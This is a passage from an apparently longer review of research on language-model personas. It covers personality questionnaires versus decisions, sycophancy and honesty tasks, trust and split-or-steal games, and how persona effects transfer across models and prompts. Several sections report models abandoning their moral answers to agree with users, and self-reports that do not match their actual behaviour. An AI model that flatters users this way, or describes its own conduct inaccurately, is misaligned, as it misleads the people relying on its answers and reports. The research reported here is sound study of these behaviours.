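In the ADHD experiments, the models' self-reports did not match their conversation, but both measures covered only what the models said. *The Personality Illusion* tests whether a trait that a model reports, or that a prompt assigns, also appears in the model's decisions.

### Four tasks from psychology

The paper adapts four tasks that psychologists use with people:

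- **Risk-taking.** Thirty-two cards lie face down. Each good card adds points, while a bad card subtracts points and ends the game. The model says in advance how many it will turn over.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then gets the same dilemma from a user who favours the opposite answer. The score is how often it changes its answer to agree.
- **Implicit bias.** The model sorts words such as "peace" and "violence" under the names of two social groups. The score shows how far the pleasant words go to one group.
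- **Honesty.** The model answers a factual question in one word, rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and later rates its confidence in the same answer again. One score compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.

Twelve instruction-tuned models did these tasks without a persona. They also took a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. For most pairs of trait and task, human research predicts the direction of the association. Extraverts, for example, should take more risks. Only about 24% of the associations in the models were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did better, with 82% of all associations in the expected direction for Qwen3 235B and 68% for GPT-4o, but only Qwen's result was clearly above chance.

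Within any one model, though, the trait scores varied only with the temperature, the random seed and small changes to the prompt, such as adding "You are a helpful assistant". These changes make little difference to personality that behaviour could reflect, so assigning the model a trait is a better test.

### An agreeable character that doesn't give way

The paper pairs an agreeableness persona with the sycophancy task and a self-regulation persona with the card game. One prompt reads "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." The researchers used three prompt styles, each with three sets of adjectives, and compared the results with the same models' results under default prompts.

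The analysis runs backwards. It doesn't predict behaviour from the persona but uses the scores to predict which prompt the model had. For the questionnaires, the logistic regression is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + β₁*z*₁ + ... + β₆*z*₆,

where *p* is the probability that the persona prompt was in use and the *z*'s are the six trait scores in standard deviations. (The regression also controls for the model, the temperature and the prompt variation.) If one score rises by a standard deviation and the others stay put, the odds that the persona was in use are multiplied by *e*^β.

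For self-rated agreeableness, β was between about 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the style of prompt, so the odds rise by a factor of 37 to 81. For sycophancy, the only behavioural predictor, β was between −0.05 and 0.32, so the odds change by a factor of 0.95 to 1.38. Someone could tell almost at once from the questionnaire whether the model was playing the agreeable character, but could do little better than guess from its answers to the dilemmas.

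The self-regulation persona gave a similar result. Its coefficient was 2.2 to 2.9 for self-rated self-regulation, but for risk-taking it was −0.14 to 0.20 and never significant. The persona also raised self-rated conscientiousness, even more clearly than self-regulation, and according to the paper it lowered agreeableness (−1.1 to −1.8) and openness (−2.2 to −2.8). In the same kind of models without a persona, both traits had gone up with self-regulation.

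Because the regression includes all six traits, the negative openness coefficients mean that, among runs with equal scores on the other five traits, those with lower openness scores were more likely to have had the persona. The average openness score may have fallen by less than the coefficients suggest, or not at all.

The effect on sycophancy may have been small rather than negligible. If half the runs had the persona and the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a coefficient of 0.32 would mean a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, or a correlation of about 0.16 between persona and behaviour. That is not far below the correlation expected between a human trait and behaviour. However, the 0.32 comes from the most effective of the three prompt styles, and the least effective style made no difference.

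The tasks gave the personas little opportunity to affect the models' decisions. The models are agreeable by default, and there was no disagreeable persona for comparison. A compassionate character may also have good reason to keep her answer to a moral dilemma, since being compassionate doesn't require deferring to others.

The card game has a different problem because the model is instructed to maximise its points. Suppose one of the 32 cards is bad and loses 100 points, while each good card earns 10. After *k* good cards, another card is worth turning if 10 × (31 − *k*) is more than 100, so the best plan is to turn over 21. A Nora Pell who wants the most points and can do the sum should say 21, whether she is bold or timid. People given the same goal still choose different numbers of cards, but a model that treats the game as arithmetic should give the same answer for every persona.

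### From broad traits to specific intentions

An obvious objection is that broad traits hardly predict single acts in people either, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.2. The same research group took this up in June 2026. Kocielnik and colleagues added a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to this theory, what people do depends largely on what they intend to do, and three things shape the intention:

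- attitude, or whether they think the act is a good idea
- subjective norm, or whether they feel that others expect it of them
- perceived behavioural control, or whether they feel able to do it.

The questions are about a specific act in a specific setting, such as "in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". The corresponding Big Five item might be about whether the respondent is "someone who is cautious".

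The experiment varied three things. The questionnaire was either the Big Five or the new one. The questionnaire and the task were either in the same conversation or in separate sessions. The runs were varied using either 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, or 30 short character descriptions. The experiment tested eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several versions of Llama and Qwen, on much the same four tasks as before.

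Each task had two contrasting policies. For sycophancy, one policy was to use independent judgement and the other was to defer when uncertain. In each run, the model rated statements about following one of the policies and then did the task. The researchers scored how well its behaviour matched that policy. The model was not prompted to be consistent. With 27 settings and two policies, each correlation is based on about 54 runs of one model.

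When given in the same conversation as the tasks, the new questionnaire predicted behaviour on three of them with an average correlation of 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions. The best Big Five averages on those three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task in a single model, three were significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and only one of the three had the expected sign.

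The comparison favours the intention questionnaire, because half its runs ask about one policy and half about another, so its answers have a built-in source of variation. The Big Five scores come from one model with only the temperature, seed and system prompt changed, so they can differ only by small fluctuations. This is like giving one person the same questionnaire 27 times in an afternoon and trying to predict behaviour from the differences, whereas the human figure of 0.2 comes from comparing different people.

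The runs with character descriptions partly answer this criticism, because under those personas the Big Five scales were about as reliable as they are in people, with average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86. Kocielnik and colleagues report that the personas raised openness scores without any matching change in behaviour. But nearly half of those scores were at the scale's maximum, which would hide differences between characters.

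### Priming or a common cause

Suppose Nora says she intends to turn over a lot of cards, and then does. If the questionnaire was still in view, her statement may have influenced her choice, which is called priming. Or the statement and the choice may have had a common cause, such as the word "bold" in her prompt or a habit from training. In that case, she would have played the same way if nobody had asked.

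Measuring self-report and behaviour in separate sessions removes the priming but leaves any common cause in place. This table gives the correlations between the two, using attitude as the self-report measure for honesty and intention for the other tasks. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour matched between the two kinds of session.

| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Separate sessions, with personas | Behaviour across sessions |
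|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 | 0.98 |

The link between self-report and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy but mostly remained for honesty. In the card game, it was already weak. Across all tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3 235B, which had done best in the earlier paper, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

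For sycophancy, the models' behaviour changed more than their self-reports, which were fairly similar in the two kinds of session (a correlation of 0.59). After a questionnaire about independent judgement, the models held out against the user in 99.7% of runs, but in a fresh conversation several of the same models gave way 75% to 100% of the time. A developer who asks a model about its independence and then tests it in the same chat will therefore greatly underestimate its sycophancy.

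For three models, including Qwen3 235B, sycophantic behaviour in the two kinds of session correlated at about −0.9. The scoring explains this odd result. In separate sessions, the task came with no policy attached, so the same behaviour was scored against both policies. The following example uses an invented model that prefers independence.

| Questionnaire about | Agreement (1 to 5) | Gives way, same session | Match with policy | Gives way, separate session | Match with policy |
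|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgement | 5 | 0% | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Deferring when uncertain | 2 | 40% | 0.4 | 90% | 0.9 |

The model's opinions stay the same throughout, but their correlation with the match scores goes from +1 to −1. The separate-session figure therefore mostly measures whether a model's ordinary behaviour falls on the side of the policy it prefers. That is worth measuring, but it is a different question from whether small changes in a model's stated opinions accompany small changes in its behaviour.

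This matters most for implicit bias, where the correlation is strongly negative. Models that expressed a stronger intention to sort words without bias sorted them in a more stereotyped way. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people whose effort to suppress a prejudice backfires, and argue that statement and behaviour must have a common origin in training. A simpler reading is that the scoring will produce a large negative correlation if the models nearly always endorse unbiased sorting and nearly always sort by stereotype, even if the two are unrelated. Honesty is a better candidate for a common cause, although the researchers treat it as provisional because its two policies aren't true opposites.

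#### What the character descriptions changed

A persona could in principle be a common cause of self-reports and behaviour, since the same description is present in both sessions. The 30 descriptions made self-reports more consistent between sessions in three quarters of the model-task combinations, with an average gain of 0.14 in the correlation. But they did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it, and they weakened the link in the two models that had kept it, by 0.25 in Claude Haiku and 0.15 in Llama.

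Kocielnik and colleagues' result is narrower than their conclusion that a customised persona can change a model's self-reports without changing its behaviour. They chose the persona descriptions for variety in demographics, occupation and personality, not for what they imply about deferring to a user. The experiment is therefore a weak test of unassigned traits, because it is hard to say how much a data scientist and a hairdresser should differ in sycophancy.

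### Scenarios tested on people first

If the problem is that the tasks don't suit the trait, one remedy is to build tasks around traits and check them on people. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for 11 narrow traits, such as sociability, organisation and anxiety. In each scenario, the respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate or how much extra to pay, and then a reason in about 50 words. A judge model, GPT-5.4, uses both to score the trait from 1 to 5.

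The researchers tested the scenarios on Chinese volunteers and revised any whose scores didn't correlate with the matching self-report. After three rounds, the correlations for the 11 remaining scenarios ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness, based on 94 people for most scenarios and 47 for two. Keeping only the scenarios that correlated with self-reports tends to inflate these figures, and the researchers didn't test the final set on new people.

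They then corrected for the judge's scoring tendencies by matching percentiles. If a response scores higher than 70% of the judge's scores for that trait, it gets the score that a person at about the 70th percentile would have. Four human raters also scored 200 responses, and the judge's score was within one point of their median 98.5% of the time.

For each Big Five trait, 14 models played a high persona (target score 4) and a low persona (target score 2). The table shows how far some of the models missed these targets on average.

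| Model | Self-report missed by | Decisions missed by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.121 | 0.545 |
| GLM-5 | 0.161 | 0.406 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.189 | 0.561 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.537 |
| GPT-4o | 0.477 | 0.494 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.655 | 0.659 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.581 | 0.551 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.941 | 0.918 |

In 12 of the 14 models, decisions missed their targets by more than self-reports did. The exceptions are the last two in the table, and for GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 the difference is tiny. The models with the largest gaps are very good at questionnaires rather than especially bad at decisions. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro came much closer to the questionnaire targets than GPT-4o did, but its decisions were slightly further off.

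The personas did change decisions, although the 12-of-14 count doesn't show it. A model that ignored its persona and always scored *x*, somewhere between 2 and 4, would miss the high target by 4 − *x* and the low one by *x* − 2, which average to 1 whatever *x* is. Over all 14 models, the average miss was 0.59 for decisions and 0.44 for self-reports. The high and low personas' decisions must therefore have differed on average by at least 2 − 2 × 0.59, or about 0.8 of a point, and their self-reports by at least about 1.1 points.

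So much of an assigned persona carries over into decisions when the scenario suits the trait. It is less certain how much of this effect is in the choice itself, because the judge also reads the character's stated reason. A character who allocates an average number of points but explains the allocation anxiously may still score high for anxiety.

Part of the remaining gap seems to come from models failing to apply the persona when they make a decision. Yang and colleagues measured the gap between self-report and decision as an average squared difference. Across seven models, a reminder of the persona just before the choice reduced it by 0.33 on average, though most of that came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5, and one model got worse. A longer procedure, in which the model states its traits, identifies which of them the situation involves, and plans an action that fits, reduced it by 0.42.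 General step-by-step reasoning didn't help, so the benefit came from bringing up the persona and not from extra reasoning. The longer procedure had only one run per model, so its advantage over the reminder may not hold up in repeated runs.

### Predicting what a character will do

Predicting behaviour from a trait questionnaire requires a theory connecting the two, and that theory may be wrong. Another approach is to ask the model directly how different characters will behave and then observe what they do. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) used the Trust Game for this in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* In the game, a player decides how much of $10 to send to a stranger, and sending more shows more trust. The amount sent is tripled, and the stranger decides how much to send back.

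Three open models (Gemma 2 27B and two versions of Llama 3.1) first predicted how the amount would depend on characteristics such as a character's age, education and openness. They then played as 50 characters. The researchers used a rank correlation to compare the predicted order of the groups with the actual order.

Openness came out in exactly the predicted order, a correlation of 1.00, in all three models and however the question was asked. The correlations for education were between −0.10 and −0.60, and those for age ranged from −1.00 to 1.00 depending on the model and the question. Some attributes have very few levels, which makes a correlation of 1.00 less impressive. With only three levels, such as low, medium and high, a random order is right one time in six.

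When predicting dollar amounts, the models also overstated the share of the variation that openness would explain, by about 55 percentage points. Models similarly exaggerated the effects of traits when they filled in questionnaires for real people. Here, the exaggeration appeared in their predictions but not in their play.

Mannekote and colleagues then put each model's own predictions into the prompt. The correlation between belief and play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When the researchers substituted altered predictions, play generally followed them poorly. Even an altered version close to the original correlated with play at only 0.30 in the larger Llama and −0.14 in the smaller. This is a problem for a social scientist who wants to simulate a society in which, say, older people are more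 trusting. All of these models are now old, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models that reason before answering may do better.

### Games in which the persona shows

Other experiments have found clearer effects on choices. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had 20 Portuguese characters play a repeated game against a GPT-4.1 mini agent with no set personality. In each round the players talk, then secretly choose to split or steal. If both split, they get 3 points each. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, they get 1 each.

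Four small open models played every character at two temperatures, for a total of 160 games of 15 rounds each. Both players split in about 74% of rounds. The trusting and the dutiful characters cooperated most consistently. Self-interested characters stole more often, as did a group that Leon and colleagues label analytical, which had the lowest share of mutual splits. That group consists of two characters, one detached and one fond of gambling. Leon and colleagues report no significance tests, so the ranking of the groups only describes these games.

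The choice of model mattered at least as much. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most games, whichever character they were playing, while two Gemma models varied their play. The opponent probably hid some differences between characters too. One character retaliates when betrayed, but the opponent nearly always split, so he had little reason to retaliate.

Leon and colleagues also cite an experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in which agreeableness made all three models more cooperative in a similar game. This fits the evidence they cite that more agreeable people tend to cooperate more in repeated games.

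In text-based adventure games, a player reads a description of a place and types an action such as "open window". Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Dynamics*, gave agents in these games high or low levels of eight traits, but not through a prompt. Their agent learns by trial and error to estimate the value *Q* of each possible action. A separate classifier judges whether an action shows a high level of the trait (*C* = 1), a low level (*C* = −1) or neither (*C* = 0), and the agent uses the adjusted value

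*Q*′ = *Q* + γ*C*.

If "open window" has a value of 1.0 and "wait" has a value of 1.5, a γ of 1 for openness raises the value of "open window" to 2.0, so the agent will tend to prefer it. A negative γ makes the agent avoid such actions.

Lim and colleagues found that in the 15 adventure games where agents scored regularly, those with high openness averaged 6.5 points, compared with 5.6 for agents with no trait and 4.4 for those with low openness. These differences were statistically significant, and no other trait affected the score nearly as much. The open agents also visited more places, but this was expected because the method rewards them for choosing actions that look curious.

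### What the persona says about the choice

The personas that changed how agents played came much closer to specifying which choice to make. One of the split-or-steal characters is a car salesman who always thinks about his own financial gain. Another is a student who refuses to take advantage of anyone, even if he ends up worse off. In a game about taking advantage of people, these descriptions are almost instructions to steal or to split, and following them takes little more inference than agreeing with "is talkative" after reading "talkative". In the adventure games, the trait acted on every choice. The trust-game prompt also explicitly told the agent to base its action on its profile.

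The prompt in *The Personality Illusion* leaves the model much more to infer. For "agreeable, supportive, compassionate" to change its answer on a moral dilemma, the model has to infer that such a person would rather please a user than stand by a moral judgement. The intention study's character descriptions leave still more to infer. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because *ActTraitBench* found sizeable shifts after assigning broad traits. However, its scenarios had already passed a test of whether the trait matters to the choice, and unlike a request for the most points, they have no right answer.

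Some behaviour may also persist however the prompt is worded. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 18 recent models carried out 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and classified their habits on 23 points, including whether a model asks questions first and whether it states its assumptions. The habits were stable enough that profiles built from entirely different tasks still distinguished the models. Yet the models' descriptions of their own habits matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the points. When Song and colleagues told the models to behave differently, some habits changed readily but others hardly changed. Phi-4 may always split for the same reason, because its cooperative default is too strong for a few lines about a selfish salesman to override.

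None of these experiments compared a trait word with a description of the behaviour on the same task, though such a test would be fairly easy to run. One prompt could call Nora "bold", and another could say she "always turns over one card too many". Each version would play the same card game in a fresh conversation, without the instruction to maximise points. If only the second Nora took more risks, the model would be following a description of the act rather than working out what a bold person does.

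## Whether persona effects carry over to other prompts and models

A measurement of how boldness changes a model's choices may not hold after a small edit to the prompt or a switch to a newer model. Companies replace their models often, and repeating every measurement is expensive. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an old measurement remains useful.

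### Measuring an effect in log odds

Each of their prompts contains one statement about the persona, such as "You accept moderate risk", then a question and two options, A and B. The log odds of A are ln(*p*(A)/*p*(B)), which is 0 when the options are equally likely. A persona effect is the change in log odds between two prompts that differ in a single attribute:

*d* = ln(*p*₁(A)/*p*₁(B)) − ln(*p*₂(A)/*p*₂(B)).

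Suppose Nora Pell can sail in rough weather or wait. The model gives sailing a probability of 0.80 with a prompt in which she likes risk and 0.50 with one in which she avoids it. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the effect in log odds is ln 4 − ln 1, or 1.39. A change from 0.80 to 0.94 is about as large, because it also multiplies the odds by about four, to 16 to 1.

If training a base model to be an assistant changes Nora's two probabilities to 0.94 and 0.50, the effect becomes ln 16, or 2.77, twice what it was. Zhou and colleagues call this multiplier, here 2, the gain. A gain of 1 means that training left the effect unchanged, and a gain below 1 means that training weakened it.

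### One gain or many

Training might multiply every persona effect by the same factor, called a shared gain. Or each attribute might have its own gain, which could also depend on the type of question. Suppose risk tolerance and gender both have an effect of 1 before training, and effects of 3 and 0.5 respectively afterwards. Separate gains of 3 and 0.5 fit these results exactly, while the best shared gain, 1.75, is off by 1.25 for each attribute.

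Extra gains can't worsen the fit to the questions used to calculate them, so the comparison has to use new questions. Zhou and colleagues score the predictions with

*Q*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − ŷ)² / Σ*y*²,

where *y* is the real effect after training and ŷ is the predicted one. (They also weight the sums so that each category of attribute and each type of question counts equally.) A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting that personas have no effect scores 0. In the example, the shared gain scores 1 − 3.125/9.25, or 0.66. If the separate gains worked perfectly on new questions, they would score 1, an improvement of 34 points. One point is 0.01 of *Q*², so it means that the squared error has fallen by 1% of the total squared size of the effects.

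The experiment covered 57 attributes, from age and country to sleep quality and hobbies. Zhou and colleagues calculated the gains from 181 questions about opinions, decisions and social judgements, and tested them on 45 new ones. They used seven pairs of open models, each made up of a base model with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a further-trained version of it. One gain per attribute for each of the three question types makes 171 separate gains per pair. The table shows the change in points from using separate gains instead of a shared gain. In the last column, the gains come from the other six pairs, and the figure is the average.

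| Model pair | Its own separate gains | Borrowed gains, one adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| Tülu | +2.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | +1.3 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | +1.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3 | +0.9 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | +0.1 | −2.0 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.0 | −3.0 |

Only the improvements for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 were statistically significant after correction for testing seven pairs. OLMo-3's stayed significant in every further check, including a chat format, reversed answer options and a new set of questions. Its training strengthened 157 of the 171 effects but weakened the effect of gender on all three types of question.

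Even the 3.1-point improvement is small, reducing OLMo-3's typical error from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds. For a true probability of 0.50, a typical overestimate would give a prediction of about 0.74 with the shared gain and 0.73 with separate gains. The shared gain alone scored about 0.62, so it accounts for most of what could be predicted.

The uneven changes come mainly from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. The next stage, direct preference optimization, trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In the three model families with intermediate versions, multiplying all effects by the same factor left 63% to 97% of the error of assuming no change for fine-tuning, but only 22% to 31% for preference training. Preference training still changed the effects a lot. In OLMo-3, it raised them fairly evenly, to 1.8 times their previous size on average.

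### Borrowing another model's gains

To test whether gains carry over between models, Zhou and colleagues took the pattern of gains from one pair and multiplied it by a single number fitted to another pair's answers. They compared this with a shared gain, which is a fair comparison because it also uses only one fitted number. The borrowed pattern did worse than the shared gain in 40 of the 42 possible transfers, and significantly worse in 29. The median loss was 1.9 points.

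They then allowed two adjustments, one for the average gain and one for how much the gains differ between attributes. The significant losses disappeared, but the median benefit over a shared gain was only 0.03 points. The second adjustment can shrink the borrowed differences until little more than a shared gain remains. A researcher who compared only the two borrowing methods might conclude that the pattern had transferred well, when the improvement came from fitting to the new model's own answers.

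This is strong evidence only for OLMo-3, whose own gains worked better than all six borrowed patterns under both methods. In a pair such as Llama 3.1, even the pair's own separate gains hardly helped, so there was little improvement for a borrowed pattern to reproduce.

A simpler test is more useful for judging whether two models respond alike to a persona. Zhou and colleagues predicted each trained model's persona effects by multiplying another trained model's effects by a single number. The median *Q*² was 0.47, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.7, so roughly half of the variation in persona effects carries over. Scaling up the effects in the model's own base version gave better predictions, with a *Q*² of 0.62 to 0.79.

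That level of agreement doesn't seem to be specific to personas. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted single sentences from reading-comprehension prompts and recorded how the log odds of the answer shifted in eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The median squared correlation between two models was 0.45 for these shifts and 0.72 for the log odds themselves, so two models can give the same answer while depending on different parts of the prompt.

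### Changing the prompt instead

Zhou and colleagues also kept the model the same but reworded the prompt, replacing "Persona:" with "Profile of the respondent:" and describing the character in the third person. This table shows how well each trained model's persona effects under the old wording predicted its effects under the new wording, measured by *Q*² on new questions.

| Model | Old effects, unchanged | One multiplier | Separate multipliers |
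|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Tülu | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.839 |

Most of a persona's effect carries over to reworded prompts, but less carries over to other models. For Qwen3, the old measurements were nearly useless until the researchers rescaled them. Using separate multipliers instead of a single one added 1.5 to 4.6 points, and the gain was significant in four of the six models.

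The gains from training also lost accuracy when the wording changed. In all six pairs tested, gains recalculated under the new wording did 0.8 to 3.9 points better than the old pattern with one adjustment. Other changes had less effect. When only the four worked examples in the prompt changed, the old pattern still beat a shared gain in four of the six pairs. When the persona's country changed, for example from Germany to India, the old pattern beat a shared gain in all five models tested, although that experiment used only 16 psychological attributes and English prompts.

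#### Why similar patterns can fail

When both the wording and the examples changed, the correlations between the old and new gains were 0.15 to 0.63 after subtracting the average gains. Without that subtraction, they were 0.97 to 0.99, which made the gains look almost identical despite the failures after rewording. Correlations calculated this way are high whenever all the gains are well above zero.

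An example with two attributes shows how this happens. Under the old wording, training multiplies the effect of boldness by 2.2 and the effect of age by 1.8. Under the new wording the numbers are the other way round. The correlation without subtracting the average is

(2.2 × 1.8 + 1.8 × 2.2)/(2.2² + 1.8²) = 0.98,

although the two patterns disagree completely about which attribute gained more. If both effects were 1 before training, a shared gain of 2 would miss each by 0.2. The old pattern, even after the best single adjustment, has about four times as much squared error. Anyone who reuses a pattern therefore has to test its predictions, since a high correlation of this kind is almost guaranteed.

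Gains calculated from scratch need a fair amount of data to improve on the old pattern. With eight questions per attribute, they did worse than the old pattern in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. They did better in all twelve with 64 questions, which takes about 36,700 prompts per pair of models. When data are scarce, pulling the new estimates towards a common value makes them more stable. Pulling them towards the old pattern instead worked no better.

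#### Names, interviews and long profiles

A persona's effect can also depend on how the prompt conveys it. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave five open models demographic personas in nine ways, including direct instructions ("You are a Hispanic woman"), short interviews and surnames. Interviews and surnames produced less stereotyped self-descriptions and brought survey answers closer to those of the real groups. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that changing the cue could reverse an effect. Conversation histories frequently lowered results for White personas and raised them for Black ones, while stating the persona's race did the opposite on two datasets.

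Smaller changes to a persona's wording mostly change the size of an effect rather than its direction. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared the advice models gave when assigned a language background, such as having grown up using a language, with advice generated in that language. It tested three phrasings of the persona on Gemma 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The difference kept its direction on 14 of 17 writing features, and the three that reversed were not significant to begin with.

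The rest of the description changes a trait's effect far more than phrasing does. Zhou and colleagues added a trait to a full profile, or replaced an existing one, and measured the effect again. It was 2% to 10% as large as when the trait stood alone in the base models, and about 9% to 12% as large in the three trained families with reported figures. At 10%, Nora's liking for risk would raise her probability of sailing from 0.50 to about 0.53 instead of 0.80. The experiment can't separate the effect of the profile's content from that of its length. Still, a researcher who tests "bold" in a two-sentence prompt should not expect the same effect from one line in a long biography.

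### Responsive models and real survey answers

A model whose answers change more with the persona does not necessarily simulate people better. Zhou and colleagues used US opinion surveys to compare a base model with its trained versions in each of eight families. They measured how much the answers varied with the respondent's age, sex and other characteristics, and how well the models' answer probabilities matched real people's answers. In all eight families, a trained version's answers varied more than the base model's, but in six of them that version matched people's answers less well.

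Overconfidence explains most of this. The measure of fit is cross-entropy, −Σ *h* ln *p*, where *h* is the share of people who gave an answer and *p* is the model's probability for it. Suppose 60% of a group says yes. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 has a loss of 0.67, one that gives it 0.50 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 1.85, even though "yes" is the more popular answer. The largest extra loss from choosing the more responsive model was 1.41, for Qwen2.5.

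Dividing all of a model's log odds by one number, fitted to human answers, makes the model less confident. In the example, dividing by 11 turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.60. This correction reduced the extra loss to 0.005 or less in every family. The more responsive model was always a trained one, so the comparison can't show that responsiveness itself is harmful.

The correction can't help when a model has two groups in the wrong order. If the model wrongly predicts that older people are more likely than younger ones to say yes, it will still predict that after the division. Zhou and colleagues used half of the human respondents to select 141 clear differences between groups, such as married and unmarried people. In the other half, 95% of these differences went in the same direction. The trained models predicted the right direction 57% to 70% of the time, and three of the seven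 were not significantly better than chance. The base models did about equally badly, so training didn't cause the problem.

Whether base or trained models match people better probably depends on model size and on how researchers obtain the answers. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 models with human answers from 20 datasets. Above about 10 billion parameters, the trained models consistently matched people better than their base versions, but below that the base versions often did better. Hu and colleagues asked trained models to state percentages for each option, whereas Zhou and colleagues read the probabilities directly. This difference may matter, because *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that in three model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the trained version was worse than the base model at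 producing answers in requested proportions.

### Moving personas between larger models

Zhou and colleagues tested only small models, and each answer was a choice between two options. No one tested the questions or persona statements on people. The gains are multipliers, so they cover only one form of relationship and can't describe an effect that training creates from nothing. Repeating the experiment on the leading commercial models would be difficult because, as Chlenski and colleagues note, answer probabilities aren't available for the Claude and GPT-5 families.

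Evidence from larger models therefore comes from their visible choices. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, had GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash play the same simulated users of home and car assistants. Some users cared most about comfort and others about running the air conditioning for less time. Some volunteered their travel preferences and others waited for the assistant to ask. The table shows the percentage-point difference in how often the assistant satisfied the user's preference.

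| Personas compared | Task | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort minus shorter running time | Prepare the home | +37.0 | +37.8 | +45.0 |
| Comfort minus shorter running time | Cool the bedroom | +81.0 | +53.0 | +72.0 |
| Volunteers minus waits, avoiding tolls | Cancel a stop | +30.0 | +44.0 | +42.0 |
| Volunteers minus waits, avoiding tolls | Add a breakfast stop | +4.0 | −36.0 | +14.0 |

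The direction was the same in three of the four rows, though the size varied. In the last row, Claude's result was the reverse of the other two. The personas almost state the behaviour, so agreement on direction is an easy test to pass. The results also depend on the assistant, and GPT's users talked to it through a different service from the others.

General conclusions seem to carry over better than individual personas' answers. In another of Zhu and colleagues' studies, two versions of GPT-5.6 played the same 1,000 potential customers of an inspection service. Distrust of the inspector was the main obstacle in 92% of one version's answers and 96% of the other's. But the two versions gave the same maximum price for the same customer and service only 27% of the time, and their prices correlated at 0.41. A company could reasonably use either version to find out what worries customers, but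 not to set a price.

The choice of model can also affect an agent's behavior more than its persona does. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) rotated the same personas among open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters in a simulated social network. With four models in the network, the model accounted for 32% of the variation in comments per post and the persona for 6%. A classifier using features of the wording identified the model 92% of the time and the persona, for which it had far more options, 33% of the time.

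Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their ADHD experiments, where the choice of model explained only 0.3% of the variation in self-reports and 2.6% in observer ratings. Their personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, so differences between personas left little variation for the model to explain. The Moltbook personas that Roytburg and Ippolito used came from AI agents on a real social network and were probably much more alike. Even with the ADHD personas, the average self-report score for the same moderate description ranged from 15.7 with Claude to 22.1 with GPT-OSS, on a scale from 0 to 36. A researcher could safely compare mild and severe cases within either model, but not moderate cases across the two.

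A prompt that improves one model's performance may harm another's. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) gave eight models questions about Igbo culture with and without ten demographic personas. All ten personas raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and lowered that of GPT-OSS 20B, while none made a significant difference to GPT-OSS 120B. The effect of a prompt can also differ between closely related commercial models. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, prompts that placed the persona in a scenario scored 7.4 points higher than plain demographic ones with GPT-4.1, but 6.6 points lower with GPT-4.1 Mini.

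## Characters induced by prompts, examples and training

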